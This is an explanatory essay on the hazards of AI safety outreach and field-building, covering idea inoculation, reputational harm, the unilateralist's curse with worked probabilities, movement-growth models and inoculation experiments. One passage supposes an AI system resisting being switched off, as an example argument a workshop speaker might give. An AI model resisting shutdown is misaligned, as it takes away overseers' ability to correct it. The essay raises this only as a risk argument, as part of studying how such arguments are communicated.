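# Risks of outreach and field-building in AI safety

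## What field-building is and how it can go wrong

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Technical researchers study how to train AI systems to pursue what their makers intended, test them for dangerous abilities and keep them under human control. Others work on law, standards and the policies of companies and governments. Many in the field worry most about catastrophes, up to human extinction. This sets them apart from the AI ethics research community, which deals mainly with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses.

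Much of what AI safety researchers need to know is already studied or practiced in other professions. Philosophers have long argued about what it means to act well, which anyone who wants a machine to act well has to specify. Lawyers know who pays when a product injures somebody, and officials know which rules an agency could enforce. These are adjacent fields, meaning established disciplines or professions whose work bears on AI safety. Outreach means presenting the field's ideas to people in adjacent fields, or to any outsiders, in order to inform, persuade or recruit them. It is one part of field-building, which is work that enlarges or improves a research or policy field instead of doing its research directly. Other examples are training courses, fellowships, grants, conferences and research agendas. If a philosopher writes a paper on machine values after learning about the problem at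 a summer school, her paper is research and running the summer school was field-building.

The field is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. These numbers are rough, because the author looked at the team pages, LinkedIn profiles and output of some 120 organisations and made an intuitive guess for each. Part of the rise may also come from a longer list of organisations. One reader noticed that each new edition revised past figures upwards and calculated that the present count could be 50 to 100 per cent too low. Still, the non-technical side seems to have grown much faster than the technical side, and it includes the policy and advocacy staff whose work involves reaching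 people outside the field.

Money has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of the field. It committed a combined $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. It has also reduced the number of steps a grant goes through, so a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for founders to start new organisations.

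### The case for outreach

The argument for funding field-building is mostly arithmetic. A researcher who spends a year on research gives the field one year of work, but if she spends it persuading an equally able lawyer to work on AI safety for the rest of his career, she gives it perhaps thirty. This holds only if he would not have joined on his own and her research that year would not have been exceptional. Grantmakers who fund this work think both conditions often hold, and they point to researchers who credit a university group, a course or a workshop with bringing them in. These accounts are evidence that outreach can change careers, but they all come from people it won over, and nobody collects similar accounts from people it put off.

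*Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community*, another LessWrong post, makes a more specific case for approaching people without technical training. Its author writes as a non-expert, after 25 to 30 hours of thinking and discussion, and claims only low to medium confidence. The post argues that economists bring mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired result. Their understanding of incentives also lets them predict what would happen if AI companies were partly liable for the damage their systems do. Philosophers bring ethics, and students of politics and public policy can compare regulatory frameworks and find out who would support them. Specialists can also save their colleagues time, since a computer scientist with a question about labour markets gets an answer sooner by asking an economist than by reading for a month.

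The same post lists four drawbacks. Established professionals may not be interested, or may cling to the habits of their discipline and resist unusual ideas. A large and varied community is also harder to coordinate and lead, and its members will disagree more. One commenter adds that a broader field could lose sight of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. These worries are sensible, but nearly all of them concern newcomers' effects on AI safety. The post doesn't discuss how a bad approach might harm newcomers' opinion of the field, which is the source of most of the hazards below.

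### Four hazards at one workshop

A small AI safety group might invite twenty law professors to a one-day workshop on who should be liable when an advanced AI system causes harm.

The opening speaker argues that such systems could escape human control. A professor of tort law presses him on how, and he falls back on the plot of a film. She goes home believing that she has heard the argument and that it is silly. Two years later, a colleague sends her a careful paper on the subject, and she does not open it. This is idea inoculation, a claimed effect in which hearing a weak version of an idea makes a person more resistant to a strong version later. The name recalls inoculation theory, the psychologist William McGuire's proposal that weakened attacks on a belief, once refuted, protect it against strong attacks later. Here, the protected belief is the professor's view that there is nothing to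 worry about. Psychologists also describe a weak evidence effect, in which a poor argument for a claim lowers belief in that claim. This differs from idea inoculation because it can happen immediately and need not make her harder to persuade later.

One of the handouts cites a court decision that does not exist. The professors tell their colleagues about it for a year, and law schools stop answering invitations from a separate institute whose lawyers check every footnote. Reputational damage is a loss of credibility caused by an action, including any loss to others whom people associate with the actor.

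Duplication is redoing work that another field has already done, without knowing of it or building on it. For example, a group might spend six months developing what it believes is a new proposal, that developers of dangerous systems should pay for the damage those systems cause even when nobody was careless. Half the people at the group's presentation already teach this rule, which is called strict liability, along with standard objections that the group has not yet reached.

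Suppose that five groups had each considered holding this workshop. Four decided the material was not ready, but the fifth rated it more highly and went ahead. No group was reckless or selfish, but the one that most overrated the material determined the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful action happens more often than it would if they pooled their judgement. One proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, is that each agent should give weight to the group's judgement instead of relying only on its own.

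### Why some fields are fragile

A poor workshop does more damage in some fields than in others. The fullest account of the difference is 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. The organisation gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supplied AI safety with much of its money and staff. In its view global health is fairly safe ground, because the field is enormous, people accept it as legitimate, and success is often measurable. A fragile field is the opposite, a young one with a disputed reputation, poor feedback and few members, in which single actions can have lasting effects. 80,000 Hours expects accidental harm to concentrate where one or more of these conditions hold:

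- The field has no reputation or direction yet.
- Feedback is bad, so that people cannot tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts have reached no consensus, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people involved.
- Another group is in conflict with the field and could use its mistakes to discredit the whole of it.
- Uncovering or spreading sensitive information can do harm.
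- Things are going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock is more likely to make them worse than better.

It thinks policy and strategy for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) may be the riskiest area it recommends to anyone. Most of the conditions are easy to recognise there. As for a rival group, a commenter on *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community* describes little overlap between "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" people online and some potential for animosity, but finds many safety practitioners more pragmatic than that. The last condition is the least intuitive. It implies that a billion-dollar year for the field is a reason for more care, because there is more to lose.

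80,000 Hours bases its account on experience and reasoning, and does not compare how often setbacks occur in fragile and sturdy fields. Nearly all new fields, including those that later thrived, are small, unproven and hard to measure, so a newcomer can use the list to see where to be careful but not to estimate how likely trouble is.

### Six routes to accidental harm

Harm here means leaving the world worse than it would otherwise have been, so even an action that helps directly can be harmful. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who treats an injured pedestrian in the street. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and does not call, which leaves the patient worse off than if the student had not stepped in.

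Plain error, from lack of expertise or poor judgement, is the most visible of the six routes. In its early years, 80,000 Hours hired too quickly and put marketing and outreach ahead of having something people wanted. 80,000 Hours also includes the unilateralist's curse in this category, along with the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by cleaning their hands. Infections on his unit plummeted, but after miscommunication and quarrels within the hospital system, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank and gave up the practice for decades. This case is uncomfortable for outreach because Semmelweis was right and had results to show.

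Reputational harm spreads by association. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was practising effective altruism. When prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, every cause he had claimed to support suffered. The harm also affected Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* notes the unwanted attention that Bankman-Fried brought to effective altruism and reports that Tuna prefers to stress its ideas over its label. People can also do smaller harm without committing a crime. 80,000 Hours imagines an enthusiast who pitches a half-formed idea to all the likely donors, cannot answer their objections, and leaves them less willing to meet the next person with a similar plan. This is close to idea inoculation, except that the donors now resist the meeting. Visible but mediocre work also does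 damage, because people judge a field by its typical work, and any given paper may be the first one a promising student reads.

A project can also draw money, staff and attention away from something better. This resource diversion is worse when the founder is unusually good at selling the project and donors cannot tell good projects from bad. A related harm is crowding out, where announcing a project discourages others from starting the same one. After 80,000 Hours said it would research how to do good with a career, others in effective altruism put off doing so. Crowding out does the most harm when people announce a project and never really begin it. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, a short set of notes for fellows of a Cambridge programme, quotes a version of this from the grantmaker Asya Bergal. In work with policymakers, an existing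 project can end up "taking up the space", so that others with requests must go through it. 80,000 Hours also describes the opposite error, where qualified people see a gap but leave it because they assume someone else is filling it.

Lock-in occurs when an early choice of name, framing or ally persists after people would prefer to change it. The best-documented example comes from 80,000 Hours' criticism of its own early publicity. When it was new, it promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job, especially in finance, in order to donate much of the salary. The staff thought this was a good option but weren't sure it was the best, and they promoted it because it offered easy publicity. People came to associate the idea with 80,000 Hours and effective altruism as a whole. 80,000 Hours has since issued several statements that most people should not earn to give, but many people still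 think it is the organisation's top recommendation.

They explain the persistence in several ways. Most people give an organisation very little attention, so they rarely revisit their first impression. Journalists draw on earlier coverage. A stated view attracts people who share it, and they entrench it further. Managers find it hard to drop a strategy or dismiss colleagues, even when they know the choice was bad. All this is also hard to notice, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

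The last way field-building can go wrong is through growth itself. Existing members have to spend time coordinating with each new one, and coordination depends on trust, which is harder to maintain in a large or changing group. A small field therefore needs a stronger reason to add people, which is in tension with the main funder urging its grantees to expand this year. The funder argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, which can be true even if growth makes coordination harder.

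80,000 Hours expects that cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", will be the most likely to take its advice to heart. If so, publishing a list of dangers may make matters worse. For example, a careful organiser might cancel a workshop for law professors while a careless one goes ahead, so the professors would meet only the careless organiser. The notes for the Cambridge fellows also try to prevent excessive caution, stating that none of the risks is a reason to stop policy work or large-scale communication.

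### What evidence can show about these hazards

The professor who did not open the paper never tells anyone. Most of this harm goes unreported in the same way, and no single method detects all of it.

A formal model can show that the unilateralist's curse follows from a few assumptions about how many groups could act and how much their estimates vary, but not whether real groups resemble the ones in the model or talk to each other before acting. Experiments are better for testing cause and effect. A psychologist can randomly assign people to receive a weak argument, a strong one or none, and compare their beliefs afterwards. But the participants are often strangers who read a short text and report their beliefs soon after, whereas the tort professor refused two years later and had professional pride at stake.

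Surveys record what philosophers, officials or other professionals currently think of AI safety, but seldom what made them think it. People with a low opinion of a subject may also be less likely to answer a survey about it. Publication records are useful for studying duplicated work, because citations show which earlier work an author acknowledges having read. If a citation is missing, the author may not have known about the older work, or may have known about it and not found it useful.

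Lock-in and loss of reputation do their damage over decades, and only historical evidence covers periods that long, but we can't rerun history without the misstep to compare the outcomes. Case reports record the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time, though they often come from participants with something to defend. People also write them because something memorable happened, so they are useless for estimating how often outreach backfires. A dozen vivid failures could come from a field where nine in ten workshops do good, or from one where most do unnoticed harm.

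## What formal models say about acting alone and growing fast

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each act alone and each trusts their own judgement, the one who acts is likely to be too optimistic. For example, if five groups each consider a workshop for law professors, the group that expects the most from it is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate is probably too high. The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If twenty companies bid for an oil field and each has made an honest estimate of the oil, the company with the highest estimate usually wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner usually pays too much. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that the agents are trying to benefit everyone instead of themselves.

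### Deriving the curse

Let *V* be the true value of an action, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. There are *N* groups, and each wants to act only if *V* is above zero. They don't know *V*. Each group has an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another and average out to zero. If *V* is negative, a group wrongly approves the action whenever its error is large enough to push its estimate above zero. Call the probability of this *p*. One group refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* groups refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The action therefore happens with probability

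*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the workshop's true value is −1 and the groups' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A group approves only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The probability of a harmful workshop is therefore about 16 per cent with one group, 50 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. It approaches certainty as more groups join, unless there is a limit on how wrong a group can be.

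The groups' estimates are right on average, but the workshop goes ahead if the highest one is above zero, and the highest of ten estimates tends to be further above the true value than the highest of two. Good workshops are still very likely to happen. If the true value were +1, all five groups would have to underestimate it by at least 1 to prevent the workshop, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

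If the five groups decided by majority vote, the harmful workshop would go ahead only if at least three of them made the same mistake. The probability of it going ahead would fall from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. The groups would also reject a workshop worth +1 about 3 per cent of the time, which is a small drawback.

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. AI safety groups read the same forums, take the same courses and ask the same few people for advice, so when one overrates a workshop the others may well overrate it too. If they all made the same error, a harmful workshop would be no more likely to go ahead with ten groups than with one. The table gives the probability that a workshop worth −1 goes ahead when the errors are independent, and when half their variance comes from a source all the groups share.

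| Who decides | Independent errors | Half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five groups | 58% | 41% |
| Any one of ten groups | 82% | 54% |
| Majority vote of five | 3% | 11% |
| Average of five estimates | 1% | 10% |

When groups make the same mistakes, acting alone is less dangerous, but voting is also less useful. A group that wants a check on its judgement should therefore ask someone who reads different things and knows different people.

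Shared overoptimism is a separate problem. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that under such a bias even a single agent is likely to do harm. If everyone is too pessimistic, having many agents can help, because only one needs to go ahead. Bostrom and his coauthors think this may be rare.

The bias reverses when any one agent can block an action, because the most pessimistic agent then decides. Suppose the five groups share a budget, each can veto spending it, and the workshop is worth +1. Each group wrongly objects 16 per cent of the time, so at least one of them blocks this good workshop 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Requiring everyone to agree is therefore a poor answer to the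 curse, since it prevents bad workshops but also blocks too many good ones.

### Three remedies

The 2016 paper's general answer is the principle of conformity, under which an agent acting for the common good should hold back just enough that the group no longer acts, or blocks action, too often. An agent can do this in three ways.

One remedy is for the five groups to show each other their slides and explain their reasons. If they then acted on the average of their estimates, and their errors were independent, the risk would fall to about 1 per cent. But talking takes time, and a group may not know who else is planning a workshop. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to publish a way of making a virus spread through the air. People also go on disagreeing after hearing the same arguments.

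A group that cannot talk to the others can adjust its own estimate instead. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, because they will win only if everybody else thought it was worth less. In the same way, a group planning a workshop can ask how good it is likely to be if every other group has turned the idea down, because that is the only case in which the group's own decision changes the outcome.

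Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires, assuming that the true values of possible actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two groups, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. For four groups, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the probability that someone runs a workshop worth −1 from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. It also raises the probability that nobody runs a workshop worth +1 from almost nothing to 6 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could apply this in practice, because the value of a real project seldom comes as a single number and each group has to guess how many others are in the same position.

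The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person works, even an arbitrary one. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the risk falls back to 16 per cent. More realistic rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, to imagine how one would go and act on the result. In a well-known precedent, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

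It is less clear who should get a vote. The people who could carry out the action are easy to identify, but limiting the vote to them leaves out anyone who never prepared a workshop because they thought it was a bad idea. It also leaves out the people who would bear the consequences, in this case the law professors, whom the five groups would probably not think to ask.

### The historical record

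The clearest case of harm in the 2016 paper is that of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly for "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many other people could have done this and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. But Bostrom and colleagues concede that history as a whole may not support them, because it is not clear that the world would be better off if people had always followed the principle of conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. The 2013 version adds that, under the principle, Galileo should arguably have obeyed the Church, an implication that Bostrom and colleagues call embarrassing.

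They have two main replies. The first is that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. The second is that past scholars may have deferred far too much to authority, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If the pressure to defer still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse. They suspect that this pressure has weakened, at least in science, where prizes now go to original work.

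*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends, and risk losing money or promotion if they dissent. Finding a better way of doing anything would be hard even without this pressure. The post lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It recommends that anyone who wants to stop a project argue about its specific harms instead of invoking the curse.

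That advice is sound, because it is easy to call any project one dislikes "unilateralist". The list of heroes is weaker evidence, because the post picks people who succeeded, and some of them were never in the situation the model describes. As one commenter points out, the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good and disagrees only about how. Tubman and slaveholders did not share a goal, so cases like hers tell us little about what people who do share one should do when they disagree.

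Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Often other people have already built safeguards. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage of development, because many later tests check for side effects. Most entrepreneurs who ignore the general opinion of their idea will fail, but society gains from letting them try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there is a small chance of extreme harm, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. He thinks future AI meets all three conditions.

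A workshop about AI is much less dangerous than an AI system. But like Armstrong's risky cases, it has no later stage of testing before the speaker's message reaches the professors.

### What rational groups would do without talking

The curse depends on each agent following its own estimate, which a careful agent would not do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, works out what such an agent would do instead. Suppose any of five scientists could publish a risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist's impression of it is right 75 per cent of the time. One of them thinks it would do good. Without observing the others, she can reason that her choice matters only if all four stay silent. If they are following their impressions, their silence means four unfavourable impressions against her favourable one. Hers cancels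 one of the four, and each of the remaining three triples the odds that the paper is bad. The odds are therefore 27 to 1 that it is bad, so she does not publish.

But all five scientists can reason like this. They then all stay silent whatever they think, so she learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression and publish after all. To avoid this circular reasoning, each scientist with a favourable impression can publish with a certain probability, which is about 15 per cent when there are fifteen scientists. Armstrong had already proved the general point in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012). If identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the strategy that works best for them jointly, none of them can improve the result by switching to another.

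Randomising helps, but only to a limited extent. If the paper is bad and fifteen scientists follow their impressions, the probability that at least one of them publishes it is 99 per cent. If they randomise, that falls to about 43 per cent, but there is then an 18 per cent chance that nobody publishes a good paper. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, whether the paper is good or bad. The post also concludes that rational agents can avoid the worst of the curse but do far better by voting.

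Ordinary people may not manage even the first step. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* compares several theories with the bids in a laboratory experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. A buyer made an offer to a seller who knew what the item was worth and would accept only a high enough offer. In one version, a buyer who considered what acceptance implied about the item's value would have offered about 3.00. The average offer was 3.78, higher even than the 3.56 predicted for buyers who ignored the implication. In another version, where the implication made no difference, the average offer was 2.03 and the rational offer was about 2.00. So the buyers could do the arithmetic but failed to consider what the seller's acceptance implied.

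*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites more encouraging results from studies of people deciding as juries and of firms bidding in federal auctions. The firms are probably a poor guide to field-building, though, because a firm finds out when it has overpaid, while the group that put off the tort professor never finds out that it did.

### How well outreach fits the model

Outreach has several of the features that produce the unilateralist's curse. Many groups can act without permission, most of them mean well, and they seldom learn how people responded to their events. But outreach also differs from the model in ways that affect the numerical results.

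The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever carries it out, but the value of a workshop depends greatly on who runs it. The fifth group may have gone ahead because it had found a better speaker than the other four, in which case its optimism was partly well founded. A group in this position should still ask why the others declined, but it should not assume that they know better.

The model also treats the action as a single event, so once one group acts, the others can make no difference. In reality, all five groups might hold workshops, and the harm could add up. A good workshop could also repair some of the damage from a bad one. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder when an action is reversible, but does not disappear. Somebody has to spend time and money undoing the mistake, the harm may spread before anyone notices it, and agents who disagree may undo each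 other's work.

The model also assumes shared aims. A group that worries about human extinction and a group that worries about discrimination may judge the same workshop differently without either being wrong. A vote between them would decide whose aims prevail but would not bring them closer to a correct answer. Effective altruists may fit this assumption better than most people, because similar ideas of the common good brought them together.

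An ordinary workshop therefore fits the model only loosely, and the 58 per cent figure is not a forecast. The model better fits a single, very visible action that nobody can withdraw and that outsiders see as representing the whole field. Some open letters and bills may meet this description. Grants also fit fairly well. If several funders consider the same project, a group that one of them rejects can apply to the next, so the most optimistic funder decides whether the project gets money. A field that gets most of its money from one funder largely avoids this problem, but it depends on that funder's judgement.

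### Awareness and inclination

Even a workshop that every group approves of can win people over too slowly or put too many of them off. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents a simple model of this trade-off for effective altruism, which then had a few thousand members. The model places each person on two scales, awareness (how much they know about a movement) and inclination (how favourably they view it, or would view it if they knew more). Nearly everyone starts with low awareness. As people learn more, some become supporters and others become informed opponents, and both groups influence people who learn about the movement later.

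He then compares two kinds of outreach. Publicity raises awareness among many people, for example through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly improves their inclination, for example through a persuasive opinion article. Which is better depends on where the movement is heading, and he describes four possibilities:

- **Saturation:** The movement has enough people to do all the useful work and needs no more.
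- **Acceptance:** Nearly everybody knows about the movement and agrees with it, as with taking lead out of consumer products.
- **Controversy:** Nearly everybody knows about it but opinions are divided, as with abortion.
- **Collapse:** People turn against the movement or lose interest, and it shrinks.

Under saturation and acceptance, the movement's final size is fixed. Outreach can only help it reach that size sooner, so publicity is usually better. Under controversy, the final size depends on what people think of the movement once they know about it, so advocacy is usually better. Cotton-Barratt considered controversy the most likely future for effective altruism.

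A made-up example shows how slower outreach can win more supporters. A profession has 10,000 members who know nothing about AI safety. A publicity campaign reaches all of them at once and wins over 3 per cent, or 300 people. Seminars reach only 1,000 members a year but win over 6 per cent, or 60 people a year. The seminars catch up after five years, and after ten they have won 600 supporters, twice as many as the campaign. This assumes that the 9,700 people the campaign did not win over do not come round later, and that there is enough time for the seminars to overtake it. If we count years of work instead of supporters, the seminars draw level only after nine years, because the campaign's recruits all start at the beginning.

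Cotton-Barratt's own example includes people whom outreach puts off. A movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually reach one million. It could recruit 300 people at once, a month's worth of growth, but the controversy would put off 1 per cent of those who might otherwise have joined. The 300 recruits outnumber the 100 people that 1 per cent represents at the movement's present size, but at its final size 1 per cent is 10,000 people. Reaching full size a month early adds about 80,000 years of work in total, while the movement loses 10,000 years of work every year from then on because of the missing members. The loss overtakes the gain after about eight years at full size, and after twenty it is more than twice as large.

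Small differences in attitude can have large effects in this model because most supporters come from the far end of the population. Suppose inclination is normally distributed among a billion people, and only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join. The group would then have about 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000. We don't know whether inclination has this distribution, and the results depend heavily on the exact shape of the curve far from the average.

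He also valued bringing one more person into effective altruism at roughly $300,000 worth of work, and noticeably improving one person's opinion of it at roughly $150,000. He admits that the numbers behind these estimates were "basically pulled out of my head", though he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Even as rough estimates, they suggest that making a good impression on someone who never joins may still be worth a lot.

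Cotton-Barratt says that awareness matters more when early work is much more valuable than late work. In AI safety, someone who expects transformative AI within a few years will care little about a loss that comes decades later, and so has a reason to prefer the publicity campaign. But Cotton-Barratt also says that avoiding controversy is especially important when the work requires political consensus. A liability law, for example, needs votes from people outside the movement, and informed opponents can block it long before the movement reaches its full size. Short timelines therefore favour publicity more clearly for recruiting researchers than for changing laws.

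He also assumes that a movement grows mainly through its members' efforts. If growth comes mostly from outside, for instance from the spread of a new technology, recruiting people today has much less effect on the movement's eventual size. This may well be true of AI safety, since many people now hear about the dangers of AI from the news and from using the products. Outreach could still change what they think of the field when they come across it.

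In a foreword from November 2017, Cotton-Barratt stood by the article's points but said he had left out the effort of coordinating a larger movement, which may mean that doubling its size adds much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem. The ideal community might include as many as possible of those very well placed to help, and few others. This undermines any calculation that counts all recruits as equal, including the ones above. If three of the twenty law professors went on to draft liability rules, they might contribute more to the field than 300 casual supporters, and a workshop that offended them would do correspondingly more harm.

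He also suggests that in a field with few credible projects, research that visibly helps with the problem may be one of the best forms of outreach. Aid for the global poor has well-tested methods, but in 2015 work on existential risk had few credible projects, which limited how much attention it could attract. By this reasoning, a group that wants to interest law professors in AI safety might do better to publish a sound analysis of liability before inviting them to anything.

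### Rare and very harmful projects

Effective altruists commonly believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than typical ones. On a graph of projects by value, the best ones form a long "heavy tail" on the right. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the reasons for believing in this tail are also reasons to expect one on the left, made up of well-meant projects that do vastly more harm than ordinary failures.

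If these models are right, a type of project can be harmful overall even when almost every example of it does good. Suppose 99 workshops are worth +1 each and one is worth −200. The average is about −1, yet someone who attended a random fifty of the hundred would have an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Judging a type of project by its best examples is therefore a mistake, and preventing one disaster may do as much good as running a very successful project.

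*Counterproductive Altruism* argues that if a project crowds out a more capable person who would have reached the same goal, the loss is as large as the success would have been. For example, if a weak group founds the first institute for AI liability law, the legal scholars who would have built a better one might turn to something else.

Another argument is that a project's value is usually the product of many factors. For outreach, these might be the number of people who attend, the share who are persuaded and the importance of what they do next. Such products vary enormously, which explains why some projects have such large effects. But multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so something else, such as crowding out, must explain why some of the large effects would be harmful. We can't estimate from either argument how often outreach produces a disaster.

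In an online discussion of *Counterproductive Altruism*, one commenter offers a possible example from AI safety itself and claims that the top two or three AI companies all grew out of the field. If so, people who set out to reduce the danger may have helped to bring it closer. Another commenter replies that the same talented people might otherwise be working at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. The two agree on the companies' origins but disagree about what would have happened otherwise, and the answer could determine whether the field's part in creating these companies was its greatest success or its worst mistake.

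## Experiments on weak arguments and later resistance

The phrase "idea inoculation" reached AI safety through a LessWrong post that has since been deleted. In the surviving comments, one reader thanks the author for bringing the term to the forum, and another points out that social scientists had been using it for some time. The post linked the idea to inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a speaker believes and what a listener already accepts.

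Suppose the opening speaker at the law workshop wants to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. The professor of tort law first needs to know three things: developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, training can leave a system with aims nobody chose, and a system with almost any aim has a reason to keep running. Each is easy to explain, but a speaker with ten minutes may skip two of them, and the argument then sounds like the plot of a film. A sound argument can therefore seem weak to her. One commenter says that such a listener keeps a distorted version and mistakes later arguments for it. Another describes students who hear a smaller version of an idea and lose interest because they think they have "got it".

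The post treated people from the same town, schools and income bracket as close together. Two readers replied that whether someone has studied a technical subject matters far more. If they are right, outreach to other professions is easy to misjudge, because a law professor and an AI researcher may have similar educations and friends and not notice how many steps lie between them.

The comments trace the idea to *The Cowpox of Doubt*, a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Cowpox is a mild disease that doctors once used to protect people against smallpox. In Alexander's example, a Christian hears that Jesus was copied from the god Mithras, looks it up, finds that it is false, and is more sceptical of the next argument against his faith. Alexander worried that people who spend their time debunking homeopathy and moon-landing hoax theories come to think that false beliefs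 are always obvious, and stop doubting their own; he was not writing about outreach.

Alexander credits a post on another blog, Gruntled and Hinged, with setting him thinking. It was probably Freethought Blogs' *Measles and the Inoculation Effect* (2014), which came out three days before his own post and already applied the idea to advocacy. In its example, someone who doubts global warming hears that last summer was very hot, replies that the winter was one of the coldest on record, and then dismisses another person who brings proper climate data. The post also states that the listener must be able to refute the weak argument, a condition that Alexander's definition leaves out.

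These examples mix several causes of resistance. The climate sceptic reuses a practised reply. The Christian has also formed a low opinion of atheists, so he may distrust arguments he has never heard before. The student has stopped listening because she thinks she has "got it", though she hasn't refuted anything and doesn't distrust anyone. Inoculation theory deals mainly with practised replies.

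### Inoculation theory and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961, using what they called cultural truisms. These are beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone hears them questioned, such as the belief that it is good to brush your teeth often. Truisms are easy to attack because the people who hold them have never needed reasons for them.

An inoculation has two steps. The first, threat, motivates a person to defend a belief by showing her that it is open to attack, either through an explicit warning or an unexpected counterargument. The second, refutation, gives her arguments to use in that defense by presenting weak counterarguments together with answers to them.

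*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with students at three Dutch universities. It used two truisms, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is very important. It randomly assigned students to read essays that raised and refuted arguments against the truisms, essays containing only supporting arguments, or, in the control group, nothing. The students then rated their belief in each truism on a 15-point scale. Two to seven days later, they all read strong essays attacking the truisms and rated their belief again. Of the 1,331 students who started, 679 remained in the final analysis.

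| Treatment | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| No treatment | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The inoculated students lost significantly less belief than either of the other groups. Students who had read only supporting arguments started out the most convinced but lost the most belief, so reading a one-sided case did not visibly protect them.

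The effect is much weaker than the word "immunity" suggests. The strong essays still moved the inoculated students by 1.40 points, nearly two thirds as far as they moved the untreated students, who had read nothing beforehand. The inoculated group also started slightly lower, which accounts for part of its smaller fall. After reading the strong essays, it was only 0.6 points above the untreated group.

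The result also depended on the topic. For education, belief fell by 1.74 points after inoculation, 2.59 after supporting arguments and 3.04 with no treatment. For antibiotics, the figures were 1.06, 2.22 and 1.40. Inoculation still did better than supporting arguments, but its difference from no treatment was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). Fransen and colleagues suggest that students found it hard to rate antibiotics without any information, and that essays written more than sixty years ago had become less credible. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known. For outreach, the comparison with no treatment matters most, because the usual alternative to a poor workshop is not holding one.

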